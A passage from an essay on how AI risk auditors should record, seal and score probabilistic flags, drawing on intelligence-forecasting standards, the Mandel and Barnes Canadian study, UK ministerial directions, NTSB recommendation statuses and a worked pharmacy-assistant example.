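Suppose an auditor works through a list of 40 risks for each of 25 systems. She flags 100 of the 1,000 risks and puts a probability of 1% on each of the other 900. About nine of the 900 should come true. If 30 do, she is badly underestimating the risks she doesn't flag, even if her 100 flags are perfectly calibrated.

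The client and the auditor should agree on the list of risks beforehand. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks an audit should cover into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. These categories would make reasonable headings. Some harms will still come from unlisted risks. These harms have no probability to score, but the reviewer should count them, because a growing number is a sign that the list is out of date.

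These entries can be one line long. A risk, a probability and a pointer to the evidence are enough until something goes wrong.

### Words and numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put its chance of success at about 30%. As *Value of Precision* (2017) retells it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report had expected people to read that as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant favourable odds.

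"Likely" and "probable" are safer words to use than "possible". *Def of Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who broadly agreed on what the first two mean but not the third. *ICs Struggle to Express* recounts an experiment with numbers that began in January 1976, when the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its major product lines.

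The intelligence agencies' current rules are a compromise between words and numbers. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that coordinates the agencies, assigns a probability range to each of seven terms. "Almost no chance" is 1% to 5%, "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%, "unlikely" is 20% to 45%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95% to 99%. This is a big improvement on undefined words but too coarse for grading AI auditors. Flags at 5% and at 20% could both be "very unlikely", although the second risk is four times as likely as the first.

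The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, where catastrophic risks from a single system may well belong. If an auditor believes that a risk is 0.1% but has to call it "almost no chance", and the grader reads this as 3%, the middle of the range, her expected log score worsens from 0.008 to 0.034. The rounding adds more to her score than her own uncertainty does. *Value of Precision* tested such rounding on a large set of geopolitical forecasts and found that it consistently made them less accurate.

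Some people object to numbers because readers can mistake "20%" for a measurement when it is a judgment. The auditor can address this by stating what the number is based on. The pharmacy auditor could write that she tested the assistant with 500 questions and has no data on how many parents follow its advice. Allowing only a few probabilities, such as 10% and 20%, also helps, because readers are then less likely to think the auditor measured the risk to the nearest percentage point. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two. It also asks analysts to name signs that would change their estimate. Both rules would work well in a flag record.

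A published report can still describe likelihood in words if the record has the number. For years, analysts in a division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat put a number from 0 to 10 beside each forecast in the internal version of a report and left the numbers out of the finished version.

### The Canadian forecasts

Those internal numbers made a study possible. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, went through the division's reports on the Middle East and Africa from March 2005 to December 2011 and classified every judgment in them:

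| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| With a number | 1,943 |
| With a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Scored, after removing 30 team forecasts and 18 with incomplete data | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division determined the outcomes. The analysts did very well, with a Brier score of 0.074. A constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.240, so their skill was 69%. Most of their miscalibration was underconfidence, which was greater for forecasts that mattered more to policymakers.

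Mandel and Barnes also checked whether excluding some forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. About 20% of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the wording was too loose. When Mandel and Barnes coded these outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on which way the evidence leaned, the Brier score rose to 0.090. In another check, they treated vague wording such as "could" as a forecast of 50%, which gave a score of 0.097.

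The first check is more lenient than it looks. If an analyst said 90% and the outcome is coded 0.5, the squared error is 0.16. But if 0.5 means the event is equally likely to have happened or not, the expected error is 0.41. Scoring all the ambiguous cases this way would raise the average error to about 0.13 or 0.14. That is still much better than a constant forecast would score, so the analysts' skill was probably real, but the ambiguous fifth of the record matters more than the published figure suggests.

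The bigger gap for AI auditors, shown in the second row of the table, is that the study left out conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". These made up 15% of all judgments, but nearly every flag is one. The analysts also didn't act on their own forecasts, whereas an audited company often acts on a flag, so an AI auditor's record will have many more hidden outcomes.

An AI auditor also should not copy the study's correction for underconfidence. Moving every forecast to a more extreme point on the division's scale cut its average miscalibration from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the correction changed every 10% forecast to 0%, which would be reckless for a catastrophic risk. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before adopting it.

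### Recording overrides

British ministers can formally override their officials. Each department has an accounting officer, a senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards for proposals: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a proposal fails one of them and the minister still wants to proceed, the officer must ask for a written direction and specify which standard the proposal fails. After receiving the direction, the officer carries it out and promptly sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the head of the national audit office. If circumstances change, the officer considers whether the direction still covers what the department is doing.

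An AI company could adopt most of this. The person who overrides a flag would sign a short statement that names the flag and gives a reason, and a copy would go to someone outside the chain of command, such as a board committee. The statement would lapse if the company changed the system substantially. Under the Treasury's rules, an improper proposal also remains improper after someone is directed to proceed with it. Likewise, an override records a decision about a risk and isn't evidence that the risk was small.

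Outsiders can't treat the British record as complete. According to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's official collection, the presumption since 2011 has been that directions are published unless a matter must stay confidential. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked the Treasury whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024. A Treasury minister replied in March that the government doesn't publish information on them (Murray, 2026, *Ministerial Powers*). The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says that some directions became public only after many months, and that each received less scrutiny during the pandemic because there were so many. A company that keeps some overrides secret should at least publish how many there are.

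The record should also show when the company never answers a flag. If the system launches anyway, the company has in practice overridden the flag, but without a deadline for answering, the record could list it as "under review" for years. Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets such a deadline for the Secretary of Transportation, who has 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The Secretary must accept the recommendation in full, accept part of it or refuse it, and must give reasons for whatever is refused. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the answer in a free public database.

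### Reasons for closing a flag

The NTSB gives every recommendation a status, and NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen. Several fit AI flags well, but a grader has to treat them differently from an agency that wants its advice followed:

| What happened to the flag | Nearest NTSB status | What the grader does with the forecast for the unchanged system |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline passed and someone applied the criteria | None | Scores it |
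| The company made the recommended fix | Closed, acceptable action | Counts the outcome as hidden |
| The company fixed the problem another way | Closed, acceptable alternate action | Counts it as hidden, and the "if fixed" forecast too |
| The system went out of use | Closed, no longer applicable | Scores it up to the last observation |
| The company convinced the auditor that she was wrong | Closed, reconsidered | Keeps the original probability and still scores it |
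| A better flag replaced it | Closed, superseded | Scores both |
| The company refused to act | Closed, unacceptable action | Leaves it open and starts checking for harm |

The last row shows the most important difference. The NTSB closes a recommendation when the recipient disagrees and more correspondence would be pointless, but a grader's test begins at that point.

Keeping the original probability after a withdrawal also stops auditors from gaming the score. Otherwise, shortly before the deadline, an auditor could claim to have been persuaded to withdraw every 60% flag that had not come true.

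Each code should have one meaning. The NTSB uses "unacceptable action" when a recipient refuses or misses a time limit, and "reconsidered" when a recipient raises a good objection or the letter went to the wrong recipient. This may suit the NTSB's purposes, but a grader who needs to know why an outcome is missing would have to reread each file.

A grader also can't work out rates from totals alone. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the agency issued 131 recommendations and closed 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable. Dividing 67 by 131 doesn't give the acceptance rate, because closing a recommendation usually takes several years, so most of the 67 must be older. The NTSB also counts a recommendation once when it issues it but once per recipient when it closes it. A grader can avoid this problem by using the flag record to follow each year's flags as a group.

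Closed flags sometimes need to be checked again. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Statuses* says the agency periodically surveys major closed recommendations to see whether recipients still comply. An AI company can undo a fix by changing one line of a system's instructions, perhaps without realising that the line was there because of a flag. The "if fixed" forecast can be scored fairly only while the fix is in place.

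### One flag from issue to closure

Suppose the pharmacy auditor issues her flag with the tighter criteria, which require a recorded overdose and a matching conversation with the assistant. The record might read:

| Date | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | If the launch goes ahead unchanged on 1 January, the chance of a matching overdose is 3% by 31 March, 6% by 30 June and 10% by 31 December. With pharmacists answering questions about children's doses from the start, it is 1% by 31 December. | Auditor |
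| 1 December 2026 | Severity 4 of 5: a child may need hospital treatment. | Outside doctor |
| 8 December 2026 | A repeat of the 500 questions produces seven adult doses for children. The auditor gave a 95% chance of at least three. | Second tester |
| 15 December 2026 | Override. The leaflet in every box gives the child's dose, and pharmacists would cost too much. | Operations director |
| 12 July 2027 | Hospitals and the poisons centre report 23 overdoses up to 30 June. None matches a conversation. Nine days of conversations are missing. | Outside pharmacist |
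| 14 September 2027 | A father asks a branch about a dose that the assistant gave him. His child is unhurt. From tomorrow, pharmacists will answer all such questions. | Operations director |
| 20 October 2027 | No match between 1 July and 14 September. Closed: the company made the fix before the deadline. | Outside pharmacist |

The claim about the flaw resolves within a week, with a Brier score of 0.0025. For the harm, the grader can score the March and June forecasts, which get 0.0009 and 0.0036. Both harm scores are good, but forecasts of 0% would have scored slightly better, and the grader needs many such flags to conclude anything about the auditor.

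The September entry shows that the chain changed the assistant because of a near miss, so the forecast for December has no outcome. The grader should score the flag at the last date before the change, as when a company retires systems that look dangerous. If the record contained only "overridden" and "no harm", a grader in 2028 would unfairly score the 10% as though the unchanged assistant had run all year, and the operations director could cite the flag as a false alarm. The auditor's 1% is also untested, because it was for a launch with pharmacists in place from January.

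The director's reason for the override is useful even though no harm occurred. With enough similar flags, the grader can separate overrides based on an existing safeguard, such as a leaflet, from those based on cost.

### Sealing the record

The record of a flag is weak evidence if someone can rewrite it later. Under AS 1215, financial auditors can't delete anything from a file once they have closed it, and anything they add must carry a date, a name and a reason. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) announced that the time allowed for closing the file would be cut from 45 days after the report to 14 days. The record of an AI auditor's flag should close much sooner, before the company decides, because even 14 days is long enough to see how a launch went.

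An auditor can prove when she wrote a flag without showing it to anyone. She runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string somewhere she can't edit. Changing 20% to 60% in the file would produce a different string. When she later releases the file, anyone can run the function again and compare the two strings. Hash functions sometimes turn out to be weak, as the once popular MD5 did, so publishing strings from two functions is sensible.

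If the wording is predictable and only three probabilities are allowed, an outsider could hash all three versions of a flag and see which one matches the published string. Adding a long random number to the file, and keeping it secret until the file is opened, prevents this. An auditor could also seal three versions of the same flag, at 5%, 20% and 60%, and open only the one that turns out best. Each entry therefore needs a serial number and the hash of the previous entry, so that the reviewer can insist on seeing the whole chain and easily spot a missing entry.

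A third party can vouch for the date instead, which is simpler but requires everyone to trust the signer. For example, the government's electronic copy of Title 49 carries a dated statement from the Government Publishing Office that nobody has altered the document since its release.

A hash can't restore a lost file, so the auditor, the company and an outside body should each keep a copy. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would suit the role of outside body, since it could also compare auditors across companies. If a company's secrets rule out sharing a readable copy, the outside body can hold an encrypted copy and the count of entries. Whoever resolves the flags should see only the criteria and the incident files.

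How long to keep the records depends on the forecast that takes longest to resolve. AS 1215 requires keeping records for seven years. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Ten years is long enough for most flags, but the code lets companies express their risk estimates in words, so those records may contain little that a grader can score.

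The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. If a flag has a one-year deadline, the auditor should ask for the logs to be kept longer when she writes the criteria. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

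### Legal exposure, vagueness and workload

A company's lawyers may well oppose keeping this record, because an injured customer's lawyer would look for an entry that gives a 60% chance of injury, followed by a director's signature on the override. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing by people who follow established practices, but that would protect auditors more than the companies that override them. American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages. A similar rule for the probabilities in a flag record would remove one reason to avoid numbers, but it would also take evidence away from people with legitimate claims. Without such a rule, some companies will probably have their lawyers commission the audits so that the results stay privileged, and graders may never see those flags.

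An auditor who expects to be graded has a reason to be vague, since nobody can score "harm is possible". ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but that instruction is hard to enforce. Counting the evasions works better. In the Canadian study, 1,562 of the 2,315 forecasts, or 67%, had both a number and a clear outcome. If one auditor's share is 90% and another's is 40%, a client should see those figures next to the auditors' scores.

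The workload depends on how many flags need a full record. An experienced analyst writing in The Cipher Brief calls the seven-term intelligence scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he worked on used it. A nine-field record would fare worse if auditors had to complete it for every remark. The Canadian division's example is more encouraging because the whole team made fewer than 300 numbered forecasts a year. An AI auditor that produces tens of thousands of candidate flaws can fill in most fields automatically. People should spend their time on the severe flags and a random sample of the others, since a record of only the severe ones would provide little evidence about the rest.

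### Reviewing the record

The reviewer should work for neither the auditor nor the company. Before looking at any outcomes, she chooses the scoring rule, the review date and the grounds for excluding a flag. She checks the entries against the published count and sorts the flags into resolved, open and hidden. She then has someone investigate a sample of the overrides that nobody followed up.

A second resolver should repeat some of the verdicts without seeing the first ones or the auditor's probabilities. Mandel and Barnes had their two experts code the same 50 forecasts, and the experts agreed on 90%. That is adequate for events that happen about half the time. But if only 5% of flags end in harm, two resolvers who disagree on 10% of flags will have more disputes than harms, and the criteria need rewriting before anyone calculates a score. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a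 chance to correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. The reviewer can allow this by adding the company's corrections as new entries and leaving the old ones in place.

For the auditor with the ledger of 1,000 flags, the report might look like this. The last three rows contain invented results:

| Result | What the reviewer reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved flags | Outcomes known for 390 of 1,000 (50% of the flags at 5%, 27% of those at 20% and 10% of those at 60%). Skill of −9%. |
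| Hidden outcomes | The true rates could be 2.5% to 52.5%, 2.7% to 76%, and 2% to 92%. For her to be calibrated, the sensitivity level must be at least 1, 2.8 and 7.25. |
| Risks examined and passed | 12 harms among 900, where her probabilities implied nine. |
| Tests with known answers | Found 41 of 60 planted faults (95% interval 56% to 79%) and wrongly flagged six of 60 harmless edits. |
| Peer scores | On the 340 fixed flags, an average squared distance of 0.01 from the median of five outside auditors. |

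The second row shows that the −9% depends heavily on which flags the company left unfixed, and the planted faults show that she can tell faulty material from sound. Without that evidence, the −9% would be a reason to drop her. The peer score means that the outside auditors were typically within about ten points of her, although they may share her mistakes. A sensible company would keep using her to decide what to fix first, but would look up the 270 forgotten overrides before relying on her exact figures.

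Averaging the peer penalty and the expected Brier score to give buyers and regulators the one number they will want can hide which auditor was right. The three AI models with a shared blind spot had a peer penalty of 0 and an expected Brier score of 0.25, and the dissenter who was right had 0.04 and 0.21, so the average is 0.125 for all four auditors. The averages are equal whenever a lone dissenter is exactly right, because her advantage in expected Brier score and her peer penalty are both the squared distance between her probability and the panel's.

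Different weights would break the tie, but no set of weights suits every purpose. A company choosing an auditor to search for unknown flaws should care most about the results on planted faults, while an insurer setting a price needs to know how well calibrated the probabilities are. A merged score also rewards auditors for improving whichever part is easiest, and copying the panel takes almost no effort. If a form has room for only one figure, the reviewer should enter the skill on resolved flags together with its coverage, here "−9%, from 39% of flags".
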